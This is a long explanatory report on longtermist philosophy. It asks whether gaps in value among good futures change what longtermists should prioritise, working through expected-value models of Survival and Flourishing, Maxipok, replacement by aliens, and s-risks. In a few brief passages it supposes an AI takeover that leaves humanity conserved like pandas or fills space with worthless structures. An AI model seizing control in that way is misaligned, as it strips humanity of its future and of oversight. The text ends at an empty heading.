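# Do differences in value among good futures change what longtermists should do, or only why they should do it?

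## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Longtermism is the view that our most important decisions matter most for their effects on the far future. Many longtermists conclude that the first task is to prevent human extinction and any other disaster from which civilisation could never recover. But the futures in which civilisation avoids such disasters may differ enormously in value. A billion more years of ordinary life on Earth would be good, but a billion years of happy life spread across many galaxies might be worth trillions of times as much. Longtermists disagree about whether these differences change what they should do, only why they should do it, or neither.

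### Longtermism and expected value

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose choice of what to study matters most for its effect on the rest of her life and much less for how much she enjoys the next few months. They use "longtermism" for the mild claim that we should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well, and "strong longtermism" for the claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. By the far future they mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as a hundred years from now. The debate about good futures is mainly among people who accept the strong claim, so in this report "longtermism" means strong longtermism.

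Nobody knows how the far future will go, so longtermists usually compare actions by their expected value. An action's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, rescue plan A might have a 90 per cent chance of saving 10 people, and plan B a 10 per cent chance of saving 200, with each plan otherwise saving no one. Plan A's expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 lives, and plan B's is 0.1 × 200 = 20 lives. Someone who goes by expected value picks plan B, even though it will probably save nobody.

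The same sum gives great weight to very large futures, even unlikely ones. Suppose we expect 10 billion people per century for a million years. If we then allow a 1 per cent chance that there will instead be a trillion per century for 100 million years, the expected number of future people rises a hundredfold, as Greaves and MacAskill point out. Some people distrust this reasoning because an unlikely scenario determines the result. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case may depend on a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities, but they think it doesn't need several others, including the utilitarian view that value is simply total welfare.

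### Existential catastrophe and Maxipok

In the late twentieth century, fear of nuclear winter led scientists and philosophers to think about human extinction in general. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with broadening the focus from extinction to a larger class of disasters. An existential catastrophe, in his sense, is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. A totalitarian world regime that never fell would qualify even if humanity survived. So would an AI takeover that left the future nearly worthless but conserved a human population, much as we conserve giant pandas.

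In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians should focus on safety, meaning the probability that humanity ever settles space, rather than on speed. He started from the idea that very advanced technology could sustain a vast population of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in getting there loses a year of those lives. But if the settled future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses only about a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point gains ten million years in expectation. For utilitarians who go by expected value, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

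He also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe.

Maxipok classifies every future as either OK or not OK. In this report, a good future is one that has positive value and contains no existential catastrophe, however far it falls short of the best. The best futures are the most valuable ones that are feasible. Maxipok counts both as OK, so it gives no weight to an action that would turn a modest good future into one of the best.

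The line between good futures and existential catastrophes is not sharp. Suppose humanity survives and lives pleasantly, but settles permanently for a thousandth of what it could have had. This could be called a good future, since people are glad to be alive, or an existential catastrophe, since so much potential is lost. Bostrom has said that becoming permanently locked into a "radically suboptimal state" counts as an existential risk. On that reading, some work to improve the future is already work on existential risk, and part of the disagreement is about how to use the term. The rest is about futures that are neither catastrophic nor the best possible. A civilisation that achieves 70 per cent of what it could have achieved has not suffered a drastic loss of potential, but if the whole is astronomically large, the missing 30 per cent is too.

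### The post that separated actions from reasons

The distinction between changing an action and changing the reason for it comes from a post of 11 December 2020 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Harling (2020), in *Good v. Optimal Futures*, started from an intuition. If some futures are better than others by many orders of magnitude, that ought to affect what we do, perhaps by making us aim at a very good future where we had been aiming at any good one. The main argument has four steps:

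1. Good futures vary a great deal in value, and some of them, which Harling calls "optimal", are several orders of magnitude better than others that also seem good.
2. It is plausible that the action with the highest expected value is the one that most raises the chance of an optimal future, rather than the one that most raises the chance of a good future.
3. It is possible that these are two different actions.
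4. So we should choose the action that most raises the chance of an optimal future, even where another action would do more for the chance of a good one.

"Optimal" is a strong word for this. One commenter suggested "great" instead, arguing that the probability of hitting the mathematical optimum is zero. The argument requires only a class of futures far better than the rest, not a single best one, and "best futures" also refers to that class.

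Harling supports the first step by comparing three futures that each last a billion years: one with humanity confined to Earth, one with biological humans spread far beyond it, and one full of simulated minds. The estimates range from 10<sup>17</sup> lives for the Earthbound future to 10<sup>45</sup> for the simulated one. A simple probability model supports the second step. For the third, Harling contrasts work that makes survival more likely, such as reducing the risk from engineered diseases, with work that might influence what the survivors do, such as spreading altruistic values or founding institutions that last.

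The argument's conclusion doesn't depend on its third step. If the second step is true, we should do whatever most raises the chance of an optimal future, whether or not the same action also most raises the chance of a good one. The third step determines whether accepting the argument changes what longtermists do. If one action is best for both purposes, a longtermist who accepts the argument carries on as before for a new reason; otherwise, she has to do something else.

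Harling's own conclusion leaves both possibilities open. The post calls it "quite possible" that the reasoning leaves our opinions about what to do as they are, and adds that it might change them. Steering the survivors seemed to Harling much harder than helping humanity survive. The firmest claim concerns the reason. Anyone who works on existential risk should do so because it is the best way to raise the chance of an optimal future, and should remember that it could stop being the best way. (A second argument in the post, about people whose values differ slightly and who would therefore pursue different optimal futures, raises separate problems.)

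### Three answers

One can hold that differences in value among good futures change neither what longtermists should do nor why they should do it, that they change only why, or that they change both. Someone comes close to holding each position, but nobody holds any of them without qualification.

Bostrom comes closest to saying that nothing changes. His view is clearest in an e-mail that Beckstead (2013) printed below his essay *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. Bostrom wrote there that extinction is "quite dichotomous", and mentioned the thought that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track", that is, draw ever closer to the best course. If they do, a good future eventually becomes nearly the best one, and Maxipok loses nothing by treating the two alike. The reason for prioritising safety doesn't change either. *Astronomical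 Waste* already rested the case for safety on the enormous population that the universe could support, so a reader persuaded by it was aiming at something close to the best futures from the start.

Bostrom qualified this in the same e-mail, saying that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if there are many roughly equally plausible futures whose value varies continuously. He allowed that global values and coordination might affect the long-term outcome in this way, and that a fuller analysis would have to consider them. Whether the rule of thumb is still useful depends on how common and how large these exceptions are.

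The middle position, that only the reasons change, is close to Harling's, though Harling never ruled out a change of action. A longtermist who takes this view keeps working on existential risk, but she no longer thinks survival itself secures most of the value. She thinks most of it lies in the fraction of surviving worlds that turn out extremely well, which we can reach only if we survive. Daniel_Eth, a commenter on the post, wrote that the step up from a good future to a nearly optimal one is far larger than the step up from no future, or a mediocre one, to a good one. He was unsure how much anyone could do about the larger step, and thought there was probably a lot more to be done about existential risk. Someone who agrees with him on both points can keep working on existential risk for this new reason.

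The case that these differences change what longtermists should do dates back to at least 2013, when Beckstead argued that Bostrom's argument from the size of the future supports a wider goal than preventing existential catastrophes. The argument applies to every trajectory change, Beckstead's term for a lasting alteration in the path that civilisation takes. An existential catastrophe is an extreme example, but social norms or political systems that become entrenched could alter the path less drastically. The argument therefore gives no special support to preventing catastrophes. Beckstead left open whether preventing them is still the best thing to do, and said the answer probably depends on messy details about particular opportunities.

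MacAskill, at Forethought, has since made the case more confidently in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). He distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future. We can work on Survival, the probability of avoiding a future locked into roughly zero value, or on Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. He thinks our chance of surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but that the future we should expect if we do is less than 10 per cent as good as it could be, so Flourishing has more room for improvement. But he concludes only that work on Flourishing is in the "same ballpark of priority" as work on Survival, because he doubts how much anyone can do about Flourishing. He calls this the strongest argument against his own view.

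*Beyond Existential Risk*, a version of which MacAskill and Assadi (2026) presented on the EA Forum as *Against Maxipok*, argues directly against the rule. It disputes a premise it calls Dichotomy, that likely futures cluster near zero value or near one very high value, with little between, whatever we do. In an imaginary case, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance that they do so this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable for the rest of time. If the future without that government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Following Maxipok would mean accepting it. In this case the differences among good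 futures reverse the recommendation, though we seldom have such figures for real choices.

The paper proposes that longtermists focus on grand challenges, which it defines as events in which people's choices raise or lower the expected value of the whole future by at least 0.1 per cent. Preventing an existential catastrophe can meet that standard, and the paper suggests that decisions about the rights of digital beings or about who owns what in space can too.

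### What counts as a different action

Whether the actions change also depends on how finely one describes them. The largest change would be to a different cause, meaning the broad problem someone works on. For example, a person who had been trying to prevent engineered pandemics might turn to the law of space settlement. A smaller change would be to a different project within the same cause. An AI safety researcher who had been trying to make advanced systems corrigible, so that they accept correction from humans, might start working on how to give them good and reflective values, which MacAskill would like them to have as well. She would still describe her field as AI safety. *Doing Prioritization Better*, a post on how effective altruists set priorities, calls comparisons between causes "cause prioritization" and comparisons between projects in the same cause "within-cause prioritization".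 It adds a third kind, "cross-cause prioritization", which compares projects from different causes directly.

An action can also change in amount. A foundation that cuts the share of its money going to existential risk reduction from 95 to 70 per cent has changed what it does, even if existential risk is still its top priority. The EA Forum's debate week in March 2025 put the question in this form. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked users whether it is better "on the margin" to reduce the chance of our extinction or to increase the value of futures where we survive. The margin is where the next unit of money or labour goes, and the best use of that unit depends partly on how much others have already contributed. So someone can think survival deserves most of the total and still give the next pound to something else. The debate statement mentioned only extinction, which is narrower than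 existential catastrophe, so a vote for better futures was compatible with working to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

These distinctions show that some people disagree less than they appear to. A longtermist who says her actions have not changed may mean only that she still works in the same field, though she chose a quite different project within it than she otherwise would have. MacAskill's "same ballpark" claim is likewise mostly about amounts. It implies that people should do much more work on Flourishing than they do now, but they can accept it without abandoning work on Survival.

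## When do differences in value change which action is best?

Suppose a longtermist can spend a sum of money either on making humanity slightly more likely to survive or on making the survivors slightly more likely to reach one of the best futures. To choose by expected value, she needs to know how much the money would change each probability and how much each change is worth. Nobody can say with confidence how much the money would change either probability, but the value of a given change can be calculated with simple arithmetic from a few assumptions about the future.

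### Harling's model

Harling imagines a limited period of danger, which ends well if humanity reaches existential security, a lasting state of very low existential risk. Let p be the probability that it does. Humanity then follows one of the post's three trajectories: Earthbound, spread across the galaxy as biological humans, or simulated. Let V<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>2</sub> and V<sub>3</sub> be the values of these futures, and p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> their probabilities once humanity is secure. If the time before security is short enough to ignore, and a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is

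p × (p<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub>V<sub>3</sub>).

By Harling's estimates, the simulated future is so large that even a one in a trillion chance of it is worth more than a guaranteed galaxy full of biological humans. So unless p<sub>3</sub> is extremely small, the simulated future accounts for almost all of the expected value, which is roughly p × p<sub>3</sub> × V<sub>3</sub>.

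Raising p by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × p<sub>3</sub> × V<sub>3</sub>. Raising p<sub>3</sub> by one point, at the expense of the lesser trajectories, adds 0.01 × p × V<sub>3</sub>. The ratio of the second gain to the first is p/p<sub>3</sub>, because V<sub>3</sub> cancels, so a point is always worth more when added to the smaller of the two probabilities.

In Harling's example, humanity is likely to reach security but unlikely to fill the galaxy with simulated minds, and p is 50 times p<sub>3</sub> (as with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01). A point of p<sub>3</sub> is then worth as much as 50 points of p, so working on survival is better only if survival is more than 50 times easier to influence. Harling suspected that survival is much easier to influence, but didn't say by how much. The post's advice is therefore conditional. If a secure humanity would probably reach the best future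 anyway, we should reduce existential risk. If existential risk is low and humanity probably wouldn't reach the best future, we should try to make that future more likely.

### How much the size of the gap matters

The final ratio does not contain V<sub>3</sub>, even though the argument began from the enormous gap in value between good futures and the best ones. The gap has to be large enough for the best futures to dominate the sum, but making it any larger makes no difference.

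To find that point, suppose every surviving future is either an ordinary good one, worth 1, or a best one, worth V. If p is 0.5 and p<sub>3</sub> is 0.01, raising p by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (0.99 + 0.01V), and raising p<sub>3</sub> by one point is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × (V − 1). The table, which was calculated for this report rather than taken from Harling, gives the results for several values of V.

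| Value of the best futures (V) | Gain from a point of survival | Gain from a point of p<sub>3</sub> | Ratio | Share of survival's value due to the best futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0101 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.0199 | 0.495 | 25 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 5 | 45 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 99.99% |

If the best futures are twice as good as ordinary ones, a point of survival is worth about twice as much as a point of p<sub>3</sub>. The two are equal when the best futures are about three times as good. When they are a thousand times as good, a point of p<sub>3</sub> is worth 45 times as much as a point of survival, and another thousandfold increase only raises that ratio to 50. The ratio levels off because survivors have a 1 per cent chance of reaching the best futures, so making those futures better also makes survival more valuable. Once the best futures supply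 nearly all of the value of survival, improving them further multiplies both gains by about the same factor.

So whether the gap changes the best action depends on how much easier survival is to influence. If a given effort would raise the probability of survival by 20 times as many points as it would raise p<sub>3</sub>, steering is better only if the best futures are more than about 68 times as good as ordinary ones. If it would raise the probability of survival by 60 times as many points, survival is better however good the best futures are. The ceiling is 50 because the best futures are so unlikely. If p<sub>3</sub> were 0.1, the ceiling would be 5.

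The last column of the table shows that a difference in value can change the reason for acting without changing which action is best. Someone who finds survival 60 times easier to influence should work on it in every row. In the top row she does so almost entirely for the sake of ordinary good futures, and in the bottom row almost entirely for the sake of a 1 per cent chance of something much better.

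### Survival and Flourishing

In a comment on Harling's post, athowes objected that the value of the future probably varies continuously, so sorting futures into a few kinds needs justification. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) avoids this problem by averaging over all surviving futures.

They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile of your probability distribution over value, so you think there is a one in ten thousand chance of anything better. Humanity fails to survive, in their sense, if something happens this century that practically guarantees a future with a value within 0.001 of zero. They assume that we can't affect the chance of surviving later centuries, so that chance scales the value of every action equally and doesn't affect how actions compare. The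 expected value of the future is then proportional to S × F, where S is Survival and F is Flourishing.

MacAskill's illustrative figures are S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which make the expected value 8 per cent of the best feasible. Removing every risk to survival would raise S to 1 and the expected value to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Ensuring that any surviving future is as good as the best feasible one would raise F to 1 and the expected value to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. MacAskill points out that raising F from 0.1 to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk.

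Nobody expects to solve either problem completely, so we also need to compare partial progress. One way is to compare equal absolute changes. Adding a percentage point to S raises the expected value from 0.08 to 0.081, while adding a point to F raises it to 0.088, a gain 8 times as large. This ratio is S/F, a more general version of Harling's p/p<sub>3</sub>. Another way is to compare equal proportional reductions in the two problems. The risk to survival is 20 points, so removing 1 per cent of it adds 0.2 points to S. The shortfall in Flourishing is 90 points, so removing 1 per cent of it adds 0.9 points to F. Because the increase in F is now 4.5 times the increase in S, the ratio rises from 8 to 36.

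MacAskill and Trammell work out both ratios for a range of estimates that they consider reasonable:

| S | F | Flourishing relative to Survival, equal absolute changes | Flourishing relative to Survival, equal proportional reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

They prefer the proportional measure, lean towards the higher end of its range, and settle on a ratio of the order of 100. But in the bottom row the two measures give ratios that differ by a factor of 99 for the same futures, because they treat different steps as comparable. Halving the problem of Flourishing in that row means raising F from 1 per cent to 50.5 per cent, and it is hard to believe that this would take no more effort than halving a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The absolute measure can mislead in the other direction, since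 adding a point to S in that row means eliminating the risk. To decide where to spend money, we also need to know how hard the steps are.

The two measures do rank the problems in the same order, with Flourishing larger whenever S is greater than F. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill noted that if F is 10 per cent, existential risk this century need only be below 90 per cent for Flourishing to be larger, though the argument gets a lot weaker as the risk rises. Even a pessimist about survival could therefore accept that Flourishing is the larger problem, but someone who thinks that survivors will achieve 95 per cent of what is feasible could accept it only if she put the chance of survival above 95 per cent.

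Their overall comparison also depends on neglectedness (how little work a problem receives) and tractability (how much progress further work would bring). They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and say that these differences roughly cancel out. If these estimates are right, Flourishing keeps its hundredfold advantage in scale and should come out far ahead. Their more cautious "ballpark" conclusion makes sense if they put little trust in their tractability estimate, which they call the least certain of the three.

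A further argument doesn't depend on particular values of S and F. If there are many possible actions, and their effects on S and F are not perfectly correlated, the action that increases S most is unlikely to be the one that increases S × F most. This is a good reason not to consider S alone. But the action that is best for S might still be almost as good for S × F as the best action, in which case a longtermist who ignored F would lose very little.

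### Which worlds need saving

So far F has been a single average. But preventing a catastrophe only makes a difference in worlds where one would otherwise have happened, and those worlds may be worse than average in other ways. Trammell (2018) gives the example of nuclear war in *Which World Gets Saved*. If we prevent one, we must live in a world where such a war was a serious possibility, perhaps because its people are disposed to violence, and that disposition would remain after the war was prevented.

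MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has an F of 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, while a badly run one has an F of 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. Among 100 worlds of each kind, 38 badly run worlds and 2 well-run ones would suffer a catastrophe without our help, so 95 per cent of the worlds we could save are badly run. The average F of the worlds we could save is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent. A point of survival is therefore worth only about a fifth of what we would estimate from the average F of all the worlds, which is 10 per cent.

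MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason for a matching discount on Flourishing, since the worlds where we manage to raise F don't seem especially likely to perish. If they are right, a point of F in this example is worth about 42 times as much as a point of S, rather than the 8 times implied by the simple averages.

The example assumes a very strong connection between danger and bad government, and the discount should be much smaller for some risks than for others. If astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth, we learn almost nothing about how well people run the planet, so a world saved from the asteroid should be about as promising as any other. A world saved from nuclear war or a deliberately released virus is probably less promising. This difference affects which risks to prioritize within survival work, even for someone who never considers working on Flourishing.

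The connection could also go in the opposite direction, so that a world saved from AI takeover is more likely to have an especially valuable future. MacAskill and Trammell mention that we don't know how much capability AI developers could in principle get out of a given amount of computation. If developers could get a great deal, the transition to dangerous AI would probably be faster, which makes a takeover more likely, but the same amount of computation could also produce more value. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument for a discount is stronger, but accept that this is debatable.

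MacAskill and Trammell credit the philosopher David Thorstad with a separate reason to discount survival work. If we have just prevented a catastrophe, we probably live in a world where the annual risk is high. We may well fail to prevent the next one, and the future we saved will then be short.

### Who would replace us

The models above give extinction a value of zero. That is too low if someone else would make good use of the universe without us. The Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if only humans died out. They think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did.

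The two possibilities affect the model differently. A successor species would count as life from Earth, so a pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals might not end Survival as the model defines it. If so, S is already higher than we thought, and preventing such a pandemic raises it by less.

Aliens reduce the difference that life from Earth makes. Suppose they would use a fraction A of our resources if we weren't there, would use them about as well as we would, and would share them evenly with us if we were there. Let f be the value we expect from our future before considering aliens, and f* the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell subtract fA/2 from both, because aliens would have produced that much value with the resources we take from them. F is then (f − fA/2)/(f* − fA/2), which is always less than f/f*. For example, if f is 10, f* is 100 and A is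 one half, F falls from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent.

Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, estimates that A is at least 84 per cent. If other civilisations used those resources as well as we would, preventing our extinction would secure only 16 per cent of the value it seemed to. A point of Flourishing would keep its value, because it improves what we do with the resources if we survive. On MacAskill's figures for S and F, a point of Flourishing would then be worth 50 times as much as a point of Surviving, rather than 8 times. Riché notes that the effect on priorities depends on how much value the other civilisations would produce. The post makes a preliminary case that they would do about as well as us, but it starts from the principle that we should assume we are typical, which is weak evidence about civilisations we have never observed.

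*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that space colonisation by another animal species, aliens or an uncontrolled AI could be worse in expectation than colonisation by humans or their descendants. If humanity's replacement would be bad enough, the possibility of being replaced makes human survival more valuable.

The existence of aliens also strengthens the case for preventing AI takeover. An AI that spread worthless structures through space would leave the aliens less room, so its effect on the universe would be negative. Replacement therefore weakens the case for preventing a human-only pandemic much more than the case for preventing an AI takeover, even though both could kill everyone. MacAskill and Trammell set aside the loss to aliens by measuring value from a baseline in which such an AI takes over.

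### Actions that change both

Many real actions affect both the chance of survival and the quality of what follows. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore splits the value of an action into two parts. Let b be a baseline action in which we simply waste the time or money, and let x be the action we are considering. P<sub>x</sub> is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do x, and K<sub>x</sub> is the expected value of the future if we do x and no catastrophe occurs. P<sub>b</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the same quantities for the baseline. Measured from a catastrophe worth zero, the gain in expected value from doing x is

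(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, the part of its value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The other term is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

Existential impact and trajectory impact conflict in Strong World Government, the paper's case of a government that ends a 1 per cent risk of extinction but permanently lowers civilisation's value by 5 per cent. If a surviving future without the government is worth 100, its existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4. With the same 5 per cent loss, the government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent. The example shows that preventing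 extinction can do more harm than good if it permanently lowers the value of the future, but it doesn't show how often governments will face that trade-off.

When an action improves both quantities, the split between existential and trajectory impact is partly a matter of convention. Suppose an action raises the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 and the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12. The total gain is 0.9 × 12 − 0.8 × 10 = 2.8. The formula counts 1 of this as existential impact and 1.8 as trajectory impact. But 0.2 of the gain comes from the two improvements together, because the added 0.1 chance of survival is a chance of a future worth 2 more. The formula counts this 0.2 as trajectory impact, but could just as well count it as existential impact. The total is the same either way, so this doesn't affect which action to choose.

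Differences among good futures also matter to someone who never tries to influence which one occurs. The existential term includes K<sub>b</sub>, the average value of surviving futures, and a small chance of an enormously good future may account for most of that average.

### Dichotomy and Maxipok

Maxipok is good advice if the actions with the greatest total impact are also the ones with the greatest existential impact. Beckstead objected in 2013 that the size of the future doesn't guarantee this. He granted that preventing extinction would do more good than improving our social norms in a way that made the future a millionth better. But to choose between two problems, we need to know not only which is bigger but also how much work each already receives, how much further work would help, and whether some part of the smaller problem offers an unusually good opportunity.

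*Beyond Existential Risk* bases Dichotomy on Bostrom's reply to Beckstead, which says that the concept of existential risk is more useful to the extent that likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories". In the paper's strict version, the value of futures clusters near zero or near some high value, and no action can move a future outside those two clusters.

To see how this would support Maxipok, suppose that every catastrophic future is worth between 0 and 1 and every other future between 99 and 100. If we avoid catastrophe, improving our trajectory can add at most 1, whereas cutting the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points adds about 10. If we can cut the risk by that much, the best action overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk, so we would lose very little by following Maxipok.

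The example works because we assumed that a large reduction in risk was available. If we could cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, that would add only about 0.1, and improving the surviving future from 99 to 99.5 would be worth five times as much. To get from Dichotomy to Maxipok, the paper must therefore also assume that we can make a meaningful difference to the probability of catastrophe and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the difference between clusters. The paper calls these assumptions fairly innocuous, but that is true only if "very small" means small compared with the reduction in risk that we can achieve.

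Strong World Government is a counterexample to Dichotomy as well as to Maxipok, because a permanent loss of 5 per cent would put the future between the clusters. A defender of Dichotomy would have to explain why such losses can't happen. Perhaps all survivors eventually converge on the best futures, or value has an upper limit that most surviving futures would nearly reach. A defender of Maxipok as a rule of thumb would only have to show that most of the lasting changes we could foresee and influence would remove either almost none of the future's value or almost all of it.

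The paper also considers whether Dichotomy might hold because the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all others. Maxipok would then have a surprising meaning. Harling's Earthbound future contains so few lives compared with the simulated one that its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. So on MacAskill and Trammell's definition, a humanity that lived happily on Earth for a billion years would have failed to survive. Harling noticed a similar difficulty and admitted that the model might really be comparing different ways of reducing existential risk.

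If we do classify futures this way, almost all the surviving futures in Harling's model are among the best, and steering towards them becomes a way to avoid existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, we should then steer whenever doing so raises the chance of a best future more than preventing extinction does. But choosing between the two projects would still require comparing p and p<sub>3</sub>, with the same ratio of 50, so calling both existential risk reduction doesn't help us choose.

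### If the average surviving future is bad

All of this assumes that F is positive. Some surviving futures could contain suffering on an astronomical scale (an s-risk), and if such futures are likely enough or bad enough, the average surviving future is worse than nothing. Suppose S is 0.8 and F is −0.1. Adding a point to S changes the expected value from −0.08 to −0.081, so preventing an existential catastrophe makes things worse in expectation. Adding a point to F raises the expected value to −0.072, the same gain of 0.008 as when F was positive.

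Work on Flourishing is therefore valuable whether F is positive or negative, and it includes making terrible futures less likely or less terrible. MacAskill and Trammell count s-risks under F because the value of a future full of suffering is not near zero. Harling thought that if the worst futures could outweigh any of the best, preventing them might matter more than everything else, even after humanity had reached security.

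Survival work can be harmful even when F is positive on average, because the worlds it saves may be worse than average. In the example of the well-run and badly run worlds, if F in the badly run ones is −1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the average over both kinds is still 9 per cent. But 95 per cent of the worlds that need saving are badly run, so the average among them is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 19 = 0. If F in the badly run worlds were any lower, saving worlds from catastrophe would do harm on average. MacAskill and Trammell think something like this is plausible on some moral views, since worlds with high existential risk may also be more prone to threats and other sources of extreme suffering.

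The worse the bad futures can get, the less likely they have to be to make the expected value of survival negative. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a view on which goodness has an upper limit but badness doesn't, and a pleasant future for a hundred billion people would nearly reach that limit. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so a future that used all of them to produce suffering would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. On this view, even a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of the very worst future would make the expected value of survival negative. Someone who adopts a limit on value to defend Maxipok may therefore end up with a reason to reject it.

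We might also have no idea whether F is positive. In the unreviewed preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that this is at least plausible, since even expert forecasts in politics and economics do little better than chance beyond five or ten years. If we are completely ignorant, good and bad futures cancel out in expectation, and survival has no expected long-term value. Kruus calculates that reducing existential risk would then do less good per dollar than certain global health charities. If we are less ignorant, which option does more good per dollar depends on how many people we expect to live in the future.

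The forecasting record is good evidence that we can't predict what the world will be like in a million years. It is weaker evidence that the world is as likely to be bad as good, because people aim for good more often than for harm. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, some future people will probably try to produce as much good as possible, and far fewer will try to produce as much harm as possible. This is some reason to expect F to be positive, but it doesn't apply to unintended suffering, such as a by-product of something people wanted.

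## How much do good futures differ, and on which views of value?

In Harling's model, the best futures need to be only about 68 times as good as ordinary ones for steering to beat survival work that is 20 times easier. Some good futures contain about 10<sup>28</sup> times as many lives as others, which is far more than enough if a future's value is proportional to the number of lives in it. But on some views of value, the extra lives add almost no value.

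### Physical scale

Harling's figure of 10<sup>17</sup> lives for the Earthbound future assumes 10 billion people per century for a billion years (10 million centuries), about as long as the Earth will stay habitable. For the larger futures, Harling used estimates from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom thought its stars could support about 10<sup>23</sup> biological humans at a time, or about 10<sup>38</sup> simulated lives per century if a civilisation used the stars' energy to run computers. Over a billion years, that makes 10<sup>30</sup> biological lives or 10<sup>45</sup> simulated ones.

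Greaves and MacAskill use a different set of estimates, which they take from work by Toby Newberry:

| Future | Duration in years | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Earth, with digital life | 1 million | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Solar System | 10 billion | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Solar System, with digital life | 1 billion | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
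| Milky Way | 10 trillion | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10 trillion | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |

Both sets reach 10<sup>45</sup> only by coincidence. Bostrom's figure for simulated lives per century is 10,000 times Newberry's, and Newberry's civilisation lasts 10,000 times as long as Harling's. But Newberry fits more biological humans into one galaxy than Bostrom fits into the whole supercluster. Any single figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands, but that hardly matters when the smallest and largest futures in the table differ by a factor of 10<sup>31</sup>.

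An error about consciousness would matter much more. Greaves and MacAskill think the leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow digital systems to be conscious. If those theories are wrong, Harling's simulated future contains no conscious beings and may be worth nothing. The largest remaining future in the comparison would be the supercluster settled by biological humans, which still has 10<sup>13</sup> times as many lives as the Earthbound future.

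The number of lives also depends on what a civilisation does with the space it has. athowes, who had objected to sorting futures into a few types, suggested treating the value of a future as Resources × Values × Efficiency. Resources are the matter, space and time that humanity controls, Values are its beliefs about how best to use them, and Efficiency is its skill at acting on those beliefs. Suppose two civilisations each settle the galaxy. If one devotes all its resources to what matters most, and the other devotes only 1 per cent to it and is a tenth as efficient, the second future is worth a thousandth as much as the first.

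athowes found it reasonable to think that resources fall into separate clusters, but was unsure about the other two factors, which physics constrains less. If they vary smoothly, they could blur the clusters into a continuous range, in which some "great" futures are orders of magnitude better than others. We would then need to know how fast the probability of a future falls as its value rises. If a future ten times as good is usually a hundred times less likely, ordinary good futures supply most of the expected value. If it is only twice as unlikely, the very best futures supply most of it.

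Harling agreed that the post should have done more to justify its two categories. Harling added that even the simulated future could be much larger if it lasted longer, and guessed that values would be the limiting factor, because strong pressures push civilisations to gather resources and use them efficiently.

### Why a wonderful future might fall far short

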